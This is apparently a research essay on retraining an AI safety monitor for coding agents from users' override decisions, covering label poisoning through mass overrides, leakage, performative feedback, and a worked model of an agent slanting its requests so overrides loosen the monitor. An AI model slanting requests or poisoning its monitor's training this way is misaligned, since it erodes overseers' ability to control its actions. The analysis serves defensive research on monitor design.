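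If the monitor also writes the reason shown to the user, the reward applies to the wording too. A sentence explaining what "python3 setup.py" will run could help a user refuse a dangerous script, and rewarding the monitor for that would be appropriate. But an exaggerated warning about a harmless command also raises the refusal rate. The log records an upheld block in both cases, so training can't favour the honest explanation over the manipulative one. A developer could reduce this risk by having people write a fixed reason for each rule, but those reasons would be less specific to the command.

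### Marks made on purpose

Some people will mark blocks as false alarms because they know this trains the monitor to block less. A developer who finds the monitor annoying will get fewer interruptions if she marks every block this way, but everyone who uses the same monitor shares the added risk. She may sincerely think the monitor is too strict.

Some overrides are malicious. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview of attacks on Google's abuse filters, describes groups of spammers who reported huge numbers of their own emails as "not spam" to shift the line Gmail's classifier draws between spam and legitimate email. There were at least four large campaigns of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any worked, but he treats such attempts as routine.

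In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues trained a popular filter called SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, then added 101 emails, about 1%, stuffed with ordinary words. Some contained most of an English dictionary. The filter learned to associate ordinary words with spam and flagged so much legitimate email that most users would have been better off without it. The attack was meant to make users switch the filter off, so that they would see all the spam. The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat easier than it was, because the emails were enormous. At 2% of the messages, they contained at least six times as many words as the rest of the training set.

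Every label in that attack was correct, because the 101 emails were spam and the filter's owner labelled them as spam. Nelson and colleagues note that an attacker who could also get emails labelled as legitimate might do more damage, by placing spam in the inbox. An override log gives an attacker that opportunity. Somebody who wants a monitor to allow uploads to unfamiliar servers could have an agent propose harmless uploads, and then override every block. Each of these labels would also be correct, so a search for false labels would not reveal the attack.

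An attacker needs few overrides to shift the monitor because overrides are scarce. In the worked example, users override 87 of 100 blocks on backup deletions. If an attacker triggers 31 more blocks and overrides them all, the total becomes 118 of 131, just over 90%, and the rule drops backup deletions for everyone. In a training set of a thousand overrides, 1% would be ten overrides.

Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group can supply. This would stop a single account from making all 31 marks and keep the most impatient developers from dominating the log. Attackers can respond by using more accounts, and Bursztein describes black markets where they buy them. He also suggests running the new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic to measure the change. In the worked example, the two monitors would classify 300 of 400 actions differently, so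 the change would be obvious, but somebody would still have to work out which monitor was right.

His third suggestion is a curated set of attacks and normal content that every new version must classify correctly before release. For a monitor, this is probably the most useful of the three, because it catches a drift towards leniency whether attackers or tired users caused it. However, it catches only the kinds of danger that its creators thought to include. Nelson and colleagues tested a related defence that measures how each new training email affects the filter's accuracy and rejects those that do noticeable harm, which significantly reduced the effect of the dictionary attack. Ordinary overrides would be harder to screen this way, since no single one does much damage.

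### Weighting the labels that exist

Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving more weight to the cases that were unlikely to enter it. Ensign and colleagues do this for policing by discarding some of the data. If police spend 90% of their days in one area, the system ignores 90% of the crimes they find there and 10% of those they find in the other area. In simulation, this brought the urn to the correct split. The correction assumes that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go, and it works only if they keep visiting both areas.

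Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried weighting in the fraud study, and it failed. Investigators check the purchases most likely to be fraud, so those purchases are the most over-represented in the sample. Weighting therefore reduced the influence of the examples most useful for training the classifier. The same method worked when they instead drew a sample at random from purchases above €500. Weighting can correct for a selection rule that has nothing further to do with the outcome, but it works poorly when cases enter the sample because they look fraudulent.

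An action that the monitor always allows can never produce an override, and weighting the data can't replace the missing label. This violates the condition that De-Arteaga and colleagues call positivity, which requires every kind of case to have some chance of getting a label. A developer could create that chance by having the monitor hold a random tenth of the actions it would otherwise allow.

In the worked example, the monitor would then hold 30 of the 300 actions it no longer blocks, and users would override about 28 of them. Counting each response ten times gives about 280 overrides out of 300, close to the 283 (94%) in the log from when the monitor blocked all 300. The 90% rule would therefore drop the same three kinds of action again. Weighting estimates how users would have responded to the missing actions, but it doesn't show whether those actions were dangerous.

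### Borrowing other decisions

Bail judges differ in leniency, so one judge may detain a defendant whom another would release. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) uses these differences to learn about cases that would otherwise have no label. When cases are assigned to judges at random, the outcomes of defendants whom a lenient judge released provide information about those whom a strict judge detained. A vendor could imitate this by randomly assigning sessions to a strict or a lenient monitor. Users of the strict monitor would then respond to flags on actions that the lenient one would let through.

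The method works only if the choice of judge affects whether an outcome is recorded but not what that outcome is. That is reasonable for bail but doubtful for monitors. A strict monitor interrupts users more often, so they may tire sooner and approve actions they would have refused under a lenient one. Calculating the error rate exactly also requires an assumption about how judges' leniency varies with facts that the data don't record. Chen and colleagues consider the assumptions behind exact calculation too strong for many real cases, and derive a range of possible error rates for when exact calculation isn't possible. Actions that even the strict monitor allows still get no label.

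The expert-consistency method, discussed in the previous section as a filter for noisy labels, was first used to fill in missing ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested it on the first child-abuse hotline report about each of 47,305 children. If a model predicted a less than 5% chance that call workers would investigate a report, the method labelled that report low risk, even though nobody had investigated it. This changed little on the real data, because few reports were such clear cases. In a partly artificial version with more clear cases, the resulting model was much better than the ordinary one, whose weakness showed up only when the test included the filled-in labels.

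The call workers could supply the missing labels because they knew things that the model didn't. In an override log, an action has no label because the monitor itself allowed it. Treating whatever the monitor consistently allows as safe would add all 75 dangerous actions from the worked example to the training set labelled as safe, and the next version would make the same mistakes with more confidence.

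### Waiting for the damage

People notice some harms without the monitor's help. If a colleague complains that her commits have vanished, her complaint is a label that doesn't depend on what the monitor blocked. Residents' crime reports have the same role in the policing model. Ensign and colleagues show that such reports weaken the loop without removing it, though in some cases they nearly remove it. For the areas with crime rates of 10% and 11%, their formula gives the first area 46.4% of patrols when reports and police findings are weighted equally. The correct share is 47.6%, and without the reports the area would get none. The model assumes that residents of both areas report crime at the true rate. Ensign and colleagues call this assumption crucial and cite evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime.

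Fraud detection relies on the same idea. Any purchase that the cardholder hasn't disputed after a set period counts as genuine. This default is tolerable because cardholders have money at stake and a statement to check, though it also turns unnoticed fraud into training examples of honest spending. It would be much riskier for a coding agent. Someone may notice a deleted branch within days, but a leaked password may go unnoticed for a year, and by then nobody may connect it with the command that leaked it. Complaints are still worth collecting because they help identify dangerous commands, but a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a command was safe.

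Late labels also describe the past, and Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that no amount of old data can guarantee the current error rate without an assumption about how fast that rate changes. The proof compares two possible worlds whose records are identical up to today. The recent decisions whose outcomes are still unknown were all correct in one world and all wrong in the other. A procedure that relies only on the records must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can't be right about both.

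### Random review

The remaining remedy is to have someone review a random sample of actions, including those the monitor allowed. Every kind of action then has a chance of being labelled, and if the reviewer judges the action itself rather than asking the user, this also avoids the noise in overrides. In the worked example, a reviewer checking a random 30 of the 300 newly allowed actions could expect to find seven or eight dangerous ones, enough to show that the update was a mistake. Dangerous actions are much rarer in real traffic, so the samples have to be much larger.

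Reviewers' time is the main constraint. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered having investigators check the purchases whose labels would most improve the classifier. They rejected the idea because these checks would displace checks on riskier purchases, and they expected investigators to ignore the requests. The same objection would apply to random checks if the same few people had to both catch fraud and gather training data. A monitor's vendor can separate the two jobs, because reviews done only to produce labels can happen after the action has run.

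Deng works out how a bank could use such reviews to decide what to automate. A range of fraud scores qualifies for automatic approval only if random audits show a low enough error rate, after adding margins for sampling error and the age of the labels. In tests on three public data sets with simulated audits, and with no allowance for change over time, the scheme automated between 67% and 84% of cases. Running too few audits delayed automation, and running too many used up the working hours it was supposed to save.

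The margin for the labels' age can rule out automation by itself. Suppose a developer will accept a 1% error rate among allowed actions and assumes the rate could rise by 0.02 percentage points a day. If the labels are 50 days old on average, the margin takes up the entire 1%, and no number of such labels is enough to justify automation. A new version of the proposer can also abruptly change the actions the monitor receives. A margin based on gradual change wouldn't cover that, so the reviewers would need a fresh sample.

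## Label leakage between the verdict, the user and the test

Reviewers' time is expensive, so a vendor will want to get what it can from the override log before paying for new labels. To do that safely, it has to track when each item in the log was created. The request and the command already existed when the monitor gave its verdict, but the user's approval came later and may have depended on that verdict.

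Mixing these up leads to what machine-learning researchers call leakage. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the prediction target that a model shouldn't be able to learn from. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it more broadly as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that comes from data collection, sampling or preparation. One of their examples is a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took blood-pressure drugs. Such a model scores well on past records but is of little use for undiagnosed patients.

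Leakage is common and usually makes a model look better than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of it affecting 294 papers in 17 fields, which they consider a lower bound. They also reran studies in which complex models seemed far better than older statistical ones at predicting civil wars. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better.

Label leakage occurs when a monitor's training or test data contains information that the monitor would not have, or should not use, when it decides.

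### Permission given after the block

In the earlier example, a user asked for a tidier pull request and the monitor blocked the agent's force push. Anthropic instructs its monitor to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The force push was the agent's idea, so the block was correct. The user then remembered that nobody else works on the branch and approved the command. This was the first time she had given permission, so the agent could now go ahead, but the earlier block was still correct.

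Suppose the monitor blocks 100 force pushes like this one, none of them authorised, and users then approve 80. If the vendor trains on the 80 as corrections, each example pairs a vague request with the label "allow", and the monitor learns that a request to tidy up covers a force push. Adding the 20 refusals, labelled "block", doesn't help much, because the monitor then learns that such force pushes have an 80% chance of being allowed, and with the usual cut-off of 50% it lets them all through. The monitor has learned to estimate the chance that the user would approve the action if asked, rather than the chance that the user had already authorised it, which was zero in all 100 cases.

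A defender might argue that the monitor needn't interrupt users if four in five would approve. Over the next 100 cases, the retrained monitor would avoid 100 interruptions and allow 20 force pushes that users would have refused. This is worthwhile only if an unwanted force push does less harm than five interruptions. That may be true on a private branch, but not if a colleague loses a day's work. The calculation also assumes that all 80 approvals were considered decisions, although some will have come from tired users.

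The approval can leak into the inputs as well. If the vendor exports whole sessions as training examples, each one includes the user's reply, such as "yes, force-push it". A monitor trained and tested on these sessions can score almost perfectly by looking for the reply, but it will do much worse in use, when it has to judge the action before the user replies. This is the same mistake as predicting high blood pressure from whether a patient takes blood-pressure drugs.

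The usual fix is to time-stamp everything and cut each transcript off at the moment of the block. Here, that also removes the only thing in the example that justified the label, leaving a request to clean up, a force push, and the label "allow".

The vendor could instead make two examples from each override. The transcript up to the block would get the label "block", and the transcript including the approval would get "allow", so that the monitor learns to allow the action only once the user has approved it. But some blocks are mistakes. If the user had already written "force-push this branch" and the monitor overlooked it, both examples should be labelled "allow", and the log doesn't show which overrides are of this kind.

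An override prompt could ask "Had you already asked for this?" separately from "Should it run now?" *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026) describes a similar problem at the Duolingo English Test, an online exam where Lee works on security. Software alerted human reviewers to headphones, and the reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about whether to flag the session. A reviewer who saw a hearing aid would answer no, to avoid penalising the test taker. If that answer went back to the detector as feedback, it would count as a detection error, although the detector had correctly found something that looked like headphones. Lee recommends recording separately whether the detection was correct and whether there was a violation. The hospital staff who marked accurate warnings as inaccurate show that users' answers about what they had already asked for shouldn't be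 trusted too much, but those answers would still contain more information than an approval alone.

### The 17% of dangerous actions that Anthropic's monitor missed

Anthropic's monitor mistakes related remarks and earlier approvals for permission, although Anthropic doesn't describe training it on overrides. The monitor missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, and this error explains most of the misses Anthropic examined. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, which the user hadn't mentioned. It also treated a user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one later, although Anthropic says "one approval isn't a pattern". Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

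Nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and they come from the first version of the monitor. The cause of the misses matters more here than the rate, because training on the 80 approved force pushes above would reward the monitor for the same inference that Anthropic identified as its main error.

Matched pairs of requests can reveal whether retraining has had this effect. The vendor tests the monitor before and after the update on the same force push, once following "clean up the PR" and once following "force-push this branch". A monitor that has become better at recognising consent will allow more force pushes after explicit requests but no more after vague ones. If it has learned from leaked permission, it will allow more after both.

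The vendor can look for the leak in the log by giving reviewers transcripts that stop at the block and asking whether the user had authorised the action by then. In the invented example, the reviewers would answer no 100 times, while the log would show 80 false alarms.

It also helps to choose a target that can be predicted from the monitor's inputs. Schubert and colleagues trained some models on heart conditions that show up clearly on an ECG, and these still ranked untested patients fairly well, with scores from 0.680 to 0.709, where 0.5 is guessing. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG unchanged, scored 0.310. A transcript usually shows whether a user has authorised a force push. Her approval would depend on who else uses the branch and how late the release is, and this information is often missing from the monitor's inputs. The comparison is loose, but it suggests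 that a monitor will learn to predict authorisation more reliably than approval.

### Users respond to the verdict

Even when the user grants no new permission, an override is a response to the monitor's verdict as well as to the action, because the user has seen that the monitor flagged the action and often why.

Lee reports an experiment in which her colleagues attached fabricated alerts to old exam sessions with no cheating. The alerts claimed that the test taker had been typing out text copied from elsewhere. Her colleagues gave these sessions to the exam's experienced reviewers as ordinary work. The reviewers consistently scored above 90% on their accuracy checks, yet they upheld half of the fabricated alerts. Using those decisions as training labels would have marked half of these honest sessions as cheating.

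New guidelines then required reviewers to find independent evidence in the video before upholding an alert. Under these guidelines, reviewers rejected 71% of fabricated alerts, up from 50%, but also 13% of genuine ones, up from 9%. The before and after figures come from two studies run one after the other, so something other than the guidelines may have contributed to the changes.

Users of coding agents may respond differently from reviewers, whose job is to look for cheating. A user wants the task finished, and may override a block partly out of irritation if the monitor has interrupted them all day. Training on such overrides would make the next monitor too lenient, whereas training on decisions that defer to the current monitor's verdict would make it too strict.

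Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory of models that influence what they predict. Their example is a bank that expects a borrower to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when people act on that model. If ℓ(*Z*; θ) is the model's loss, or error, on a data point *Z*, its *performative risk* is

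PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ).

In ordinary machine learning the data distribution stays the same whichever model the developer chooses. Here it changes with the model, and each round of retraining fits the new model to data that the previous one helped to produce:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₜ).

If retraining returns the same model, that model is *performatively stable*, meaning that it fits the data it generates at least as well as any other model would. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

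A stable monitor can still be wrong. Suppose a monitor displays a risk score *s* with each block. For some kind of deployment change, users who saw no score would refuse 30% of the time, and the displayed score raises the refusal rate by half its own value, to 0.3 + 0.5*s*. If the monitor starts with a score of 0.3, users refuse 45% of the time. Retraining moves the score to 0.45, which raises the refusal rate to 52.5%, and further retraining continues this until both settle at 60%. The monitor then looks calibrated because it displays 0.6 and users refuse 60% of the time, but they would have refused only half as often without seeing a score. If the score instead lowered the refusal rate by half its value, both figures would settle at 20%.

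In this example only the users' responses change, while the actions stay the same. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) calls this restricted case outcome performativity. Researchers have also proved convergence in more complicated settings. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field that shares its main title with the original paper, describes one in which people can lose trust in a model after it makes inaccurate predictions. However, a monitor that has converged on the wrong score gives the vendor no further sign of trouble.

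### Retraining on outcomes that the model influenced

In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated such a loop with the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died. In their scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and the doctor believes it. The patient then receives palliative care instead of treatment and dies, so the record appears to confirm the prediction. To simulate this, they changed a patient's label from "survived" to "died" whenever the model raised a false alarm and the doctor trusted it. They then retrained the model on the altered records, reset its threshold to give a 20% false-positive rate on the data available, and tested it on patients whose labels they hadn't changed.

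When doctors always trusted the model, its false-positive rate on the untouched patients rose with each update, while its AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed level. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order, but the altered labels had shifted the point at which it raised an alarm. A hospital that tracked only the AUC would have missed the rise in false positives.

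Adam and colleagues also ran the simulation in calendar order. A model updated every year on clean labels did much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and never updated. But the frozen model did better than one updated on labels that its earlier versions had influenced. So a fixed monitor does fall behind, but updating it on override decisions is an improvement only if those labels are reasonably clean.

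The effect was much smaller when doctors were more sceptical or when every update included the original training data. Models updated only on the latest data were among the worst, although earlier work had recommended refitting on the past year's data to keep up with changes at the same hospital. A vendor that retrains each week on that week's overrides would be making this riskier kind of update.

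The most successful fix was to discard every new case in which the model had predicted death. This worked almost as well as removing only the false labels, which nobody could do in practice. An override log covers only blocked actions, so applying the same fix to it would leave nothing to train on.

Adam and colleagues describe their simulation as a worst-case analysis. In it, a trusted false alarm kills the patient, and nobody can find out afterwards whether she would have lived. With override training, the monitor's vendor is in a better position, because a user's response doesn't change how dangerous a force push was and a reviewer may therefore still be able to work out the right label.

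Correct warnings can spoil the records too. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated doctors who act on a correct warning and save the patient, which leaves a record of someone who looked likely to die and didn't. Even when only 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, one round of retraining cut the model's specificity, the share of survivors it doesn't flag, from 0.44 to 0.27. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients the model had correctly cleared would die of neglect, which may account for part of the drop. Removing the patients whose doctors had followed a prediction, or marking them in the data, didn't fully restore performance.

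A monitor's vendor would run into this problem if it used damage reports as labels. A correctly blocked deletion causes no damage, so it would look like a false alarm. Only actions that ran can provide these labels.

The vendor could measure how much the verdict affects users by randomly showing some of them the monitor's reason and others a neutral request for approval, for the same kind of blocked action. A difference in refusal rates would show that the reason affects users' decisions but not whether it improves them, since a good warning should make people refuse dangerous commands more often. To find out, the vendor would need to plant some commands that it already knows are safe or dangerous. Extra refusals among users who saw the reason would be errors caused by the monitor if the commands were safe, and a benefit if they were dangerous.

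### Testing on the log used for tuning

The same log can also mislead a vendor about whether its monitor has improved. Suppose the vendor collects a month of false-positive marks, rewrites the monitor's instructions until those blocks disappear, then reruns the same month to measure the false-positive rate. The rate will fall even if the new instructions only exempt the specific commands users complained about. Kapoor and Narayanan call testing on the training data a textbook error.

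Choosing between versions of a monitor by their test results is enough to cause this kind of leakage, even if nobody updates the weights. Suppose a vendor writes ten versions of the instructions, each of which really misses 17% of dangerous actions, and tests them all on 52 cases. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will miss about five cases on average, so the vendor will report a miss rate of about 9% for a monitor that is no better than the other nine. Real versions tend to miss the same cases, so the effect is smaller in practice.

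Anthropic's published results carry a mild risk of this kind of leakage. It tuned the quick first stage of its monitor on the same 52 actions it used to measure that stage's 6.6% miss rate. It also compared designs on its test set of overeager actions, for instance to decide how much of the transcript the monitor should read. The reported rates may therefore be slightly too favourable, although a handful of prompt changes left little room to overfit, and Anthropic published a rather unflattering 17% miss rate for the full system. Apollo Research's second round of attacks on the monitor was a cleaner test, because Anthropic had never had access to those attacks.

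A vendor that wants to know how well its monitor will work for new customers has to keep whole customers out of the training data, and the test data should come from a later period. Testing on a random tenth of the log wouldn't be enough, because users repeat themselves. Someone's push to a branch on Monday could be in the training data, and the same person's push to that branch on Thursday could be in the test data. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a medical study that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but had images of the same patients in both sets.

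Even if the test overrides are completely separate from the training set, a monitor trained to predict overrides will probably predict them well. If it has learned that users approve "python3 setup.py" without reading the script, its verdicts will match those of users who do the same next month, and its measured false-positive rate will fall although it detects no more danger than before. The vendor can check for this by also scoring the monitor against reviewers' labels. If agreement with users rises and agreement with reviewers doesn't, the monitor has only become better at predicting users.

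Engineers often check for leakage by releasing a model on a small scale and watching how it performs. A small release of a monitor would quickly show whether false alarms had really fallen, but it would take much longer to show an increase in missed dangers.

### How much careful handling can fix

A defender of override training can fairly say that most of these are ordinary mistakes with known remedies. *Leakage in data mining* argues that a simple approach to data management, followed by what it calls a learn-predict separation, is enough to avoid leakage. Time-stamping the inputs keeps the user's later approval out of what the monitor reads. Reviewers who can't see the verdict or the user's response can relabel the actions without being swayed by either, and test data that nobody uses for tuning gives a score that tuning hasn't inflated. A vendor that does all three will have removed much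 of the leakage described here.

If the monitor blocked every action being relabelled, hiding the verdict achieves little, because the reviewers will soon work out that all the actions were blocked. The vendor has to mix in actions that the monitor allowed. It also has to cut each transcript off before the agent's next message, which may reveal the block.

Reviewers will find it harder to work out whether the user consented to an action than whether the action was dangerous. The user may have agreed to the force push on a call with a colleague, which the transcript would not show. What the user wrote can also be ambiguous. Anthropic's monitor has to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction, but many people say it when they want the thing fixed. A written rule like this will make reviewers more consistent, but their labels will then reflect the judgment of whoever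 wrote the rule as much as the user's intent.

Each time a vendor changes something in response to a test score, the test also becomes a little more like training data, so the vendor needs new cases. Dangerous cases are hard to replace, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to record and label it. Anthropic's 52 dangerous cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. A test built this way can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed, even if the vendor keeps it carefully separated from the training data.

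## How a proposer can steer the monitor through the user

Even a vendor that handles its log this carefully may not know what led to each override. The proposer decides what to request, when to request it, and often how to explain it.

Before force-pushing the branch in our example, the agent might tell the developer that the push will delete whatever her colleagues have added since the morning, or only that it will finish the clean-up she asked for. Both messages can be true, but she is more likely to override the block after reading the second. A request is *plain* if it states the risk, and *slanted* if its wording makes an override more likely without making the action any safer.

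When a user overrides the monitor, the blocked action runs and the proposer's task gets done. With a fixed monitor, the proposer normally gains nothing further. Under override training, the override also becomes a training label, so the monitor is more likely to let similar actions through later without anyone's approval.

The proposer can get this later gain without persuading anyone. If it happens to attempt many harmless uploads that the monitor blocks, users acting in good faith will override the blocks, and their overrides will loosen the monitor just as a deliberate attack would. Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so a proposer that leaves its riskiest requests until then will get more overrides.

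### Eleven tasks, with and without retraining

Suppose a proposer faces 11 similar tasks. In each, the monitor blocks a risky action that would earn the proposer a reward of 1, and a safe alternative would earn 0.6. The proposer can ask for an override, and it falls back on the safe alternative if the user refuses. Users override the block 20% of the time after a plain request and 80% of the time after a slanted one. Slanting costs 0.3, perhaps because it takes extra steps. The average reward for one task is then:

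- plain: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68
- slanted: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.62

With a fixed monitor, the tasks don't affect one another, so the totals are 11 times these figures. Now suppose that the user's first decision retrains the monitor. After an override it allows the risky action in the other ten tasks, and after a refusal it blocks all ten with no chance to ask again. The proposer has to slant only once:

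- plain: 0.68 + 10 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 7.48
- slanted: 0.62 + 10 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 9.82

| | Fixed monitor | First decision retrains the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 7.48 | 7.48 |
| Slanted requests | 6.82 | 9.82 |

Slanting benefits the proposer only if the monitor is retrained. It raises the chance of an override by 60 percentage points, and the risky action scores 0.4 more than the alternative, so slanting gains 0.24 for each task it affects. Without retraining it affects one task, and the gain is smaller than the 0.3 deduction for slanting. With retraining it affects eleven, and the gain is much larger than the deduction. This would still be true if the proposer could keep making plain requests after a refusal, when the totals under retraining would be 8.12 without slanting and 9.98 with it.

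A single override would rarely change a real monitor this much, but a smaller change can be enough to make up for what the proposer loses by slanting. Slanting loses 0.06 on one task, so it breaks even if each override lets through an average of 0.25 extra risky actions later. An override that raised each later risky action's chance of passing by 0.01 percentage points would reach that level after 2,500 tasks, provided training gave the proposer credit for all of them.

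The 20% override rate is the least realistic number here, since Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of dangerous commands. With users who approve that often, slanting would raise the total under retraining only from 10.40 to 10.70, even if it made an override certain. The incentive to slant is therefore strongest with careful users, whose overrides would otherwise be the best labels in the log.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

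Override training treats the share of blocks that users override as a measure of how often the monitor is wrong. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways such a measure can fail once somebody optimises for it, all of which can affect a monitor.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Similarly, a developer who exempts the kinds of action with the highest override rates will include some that rank high only because users were careless that month. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart to deal with, because Bayesian statistics can allow for the expected error.

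*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into unfamiliar conditions where the correlation between a proxy and its goal no longer holds. Users made their past decisions about force pushes while the monitor was blocking those pushes. If the monitor starts letting force pushes through freely, agents may use them routinely, including on branches where nobody would have tried one before.

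In *causal* Goodhart, the measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies models optimised against an imperfect learned reward, gives answer length as an example. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but padding an answer doesn't improve it. Likewise, a developer who knows her branch well may override mostly when a push is safe, but persuading her to override more often doesn't make any push safer.

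*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when an agent manipulates the measure for its own ends, as a proposer does if it slants its requests so that the monitor becomes more lenient. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this as unlikely in the models tested in 2022 but entirely plausible in more capable ones.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this last category is defined by what agents do, whereas regressional and extremal effects have statistical definitions. This matters in practice because a slanted request produces the same log entry whether the proposer worded it that way by accident or learned the wording because it loosens the monitor, so the vendor can't tell the two cases apart from the log. But a slant that training rewards will tend to grow, while an accidental one may stay as it is.

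### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a similar problem for an agent that learns its reward function while already trying to maximise it. In their example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and adopts whatever career that parent recommends. Success comes more easily in banking, so the banker reward function pays 10 and the doctor reward function pays 1. Whether the child is really learning anything depends on what the parents would say:

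| What the parents would say | Result of asking the mother | Result of asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Even chance of each career | Even chance of each career | Uninfluenceable |
| Each answer is equally likely, independently of the other parent's | Even chance of each career | Even chance of each career | Unriggable but influenceable |
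| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

In the last case, a child who knows what each parent will say is simply choosing a career by choosing whom to ask.

To define these terms, let *h* be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let π be its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. A learning process gives each reward function *R* a probability P(*R* | *h*). The expected result of a history is then

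*e*(*h*) = Σ P(*R* | *h*) *R*, summed over the possible reward functions.

The process is *unriggable* if, from any point in the interaction, the average of *e*(*h*) over possible futures is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the agent can shift the expected result through its own behaviour.

*Uninfluenceable* is a stronger condition. It requires the environment, μ, to settle which reward function is right, so that the agent can only find out about it:

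P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) P(μ | *h*), summed over the possible environments.

If the parents agree, μ includes a fact about which career they favour, and asking either one reveals it. If they answer independently, they may disagree, and then the result depends on whom the child asks. The process is still unriggable because the child can't predict the answers, and so neither choice makes banking more likely on average.

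An agent can sometimes exploit even an unriggable process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for winning a game of chess, with a coin toss deciding which side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can arrange to be rewarded for its opponent's win instead. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent gains by making the swap.

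### What carries over to a monitor

Armstrong and colleagues define riggability for reward functions, but their definition needs only a set of possible results that can be averaged, so it also fits a monitor described by the chance that it blocks each action. The log must also depend on the proposer's behaviour, and the vendor must update the monitor from the log. Override training meets both conditions. In the 11-task example, the retrained monitor has a 20% chance of allowing the risky action if the proposer asks plainly and an 80% chance if it slants the request, so the process is riggable. A fixed monitor stays the same in both cases.

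Riggability doesn't show that anything will push the monitor in a bad direction. An honest proposer that never attempts a force push also changes what the monitor learns. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the property is too common to be an objection on its own.

The agent that Armstrong and colleagues describe has a stake in the outcome because it maximises the reward function it is learning. A proposer's reward function can stay the same while the monitor changes, so the proposer has a stake only if it gets more reward when risky actions run and its training takes later verdicts into account. If both are true, some of the odd behaviour that Armstrong and colleagues describe also applies to the proposer.

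For instance, the child might give up some reward to get the answer it wants. Suppose asking the mother lowers its reward by 1. The child still asks her and ends up with 9 as a banker, because asking the father would make it a doctor with a reward of 1. Yet asking the mother is worse than asking the father under either reward function taken alone. Slanting is worse in the same way, since the proposer loses 0.06 on average in the first task whichever monitor results, but slanting makes the lenient monitor more likely.

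The agent can also avoid learning. In one simulation, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until it asked, its reward was an even mixture of the two reward functions, so it went for the banker's money without asking. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the doctor's reward function, which was the correct one. Similarly, a proposer that expects a user to refuse a request could take the safe alternative without asking. This is good behaviour in each case, but it keeps refusals, the more informative labels, out of the log.

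### Feedback tampering and two remedies

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use the term *feedback tampering* for an agent's improper influence on the feedback that trains its reward function. They say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so increases the reward it observes. In their example, the agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function wrongly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. An agent that maximises observed reward avoids the user, alters its own reward function to reward both, and collects both.

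One remedy is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function, as though that function would never change. The agent in the example then gains nothing by altering the reward function or avoiding the user, and it gathers diamonds once the user has corrected it. The proof assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. A monitor breaks this assumption because it decides which actions run. A proposer whose reward function never changes can still gain from a more lenient monitor. To remove that gain, the vendor would have to calculate the proposer's reward as though the monitor, too, would never change.

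The other remedy is to base the reward on a counterfactual. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward somebody would have written had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. They show that this method can make any such learning process uninfluenceable.

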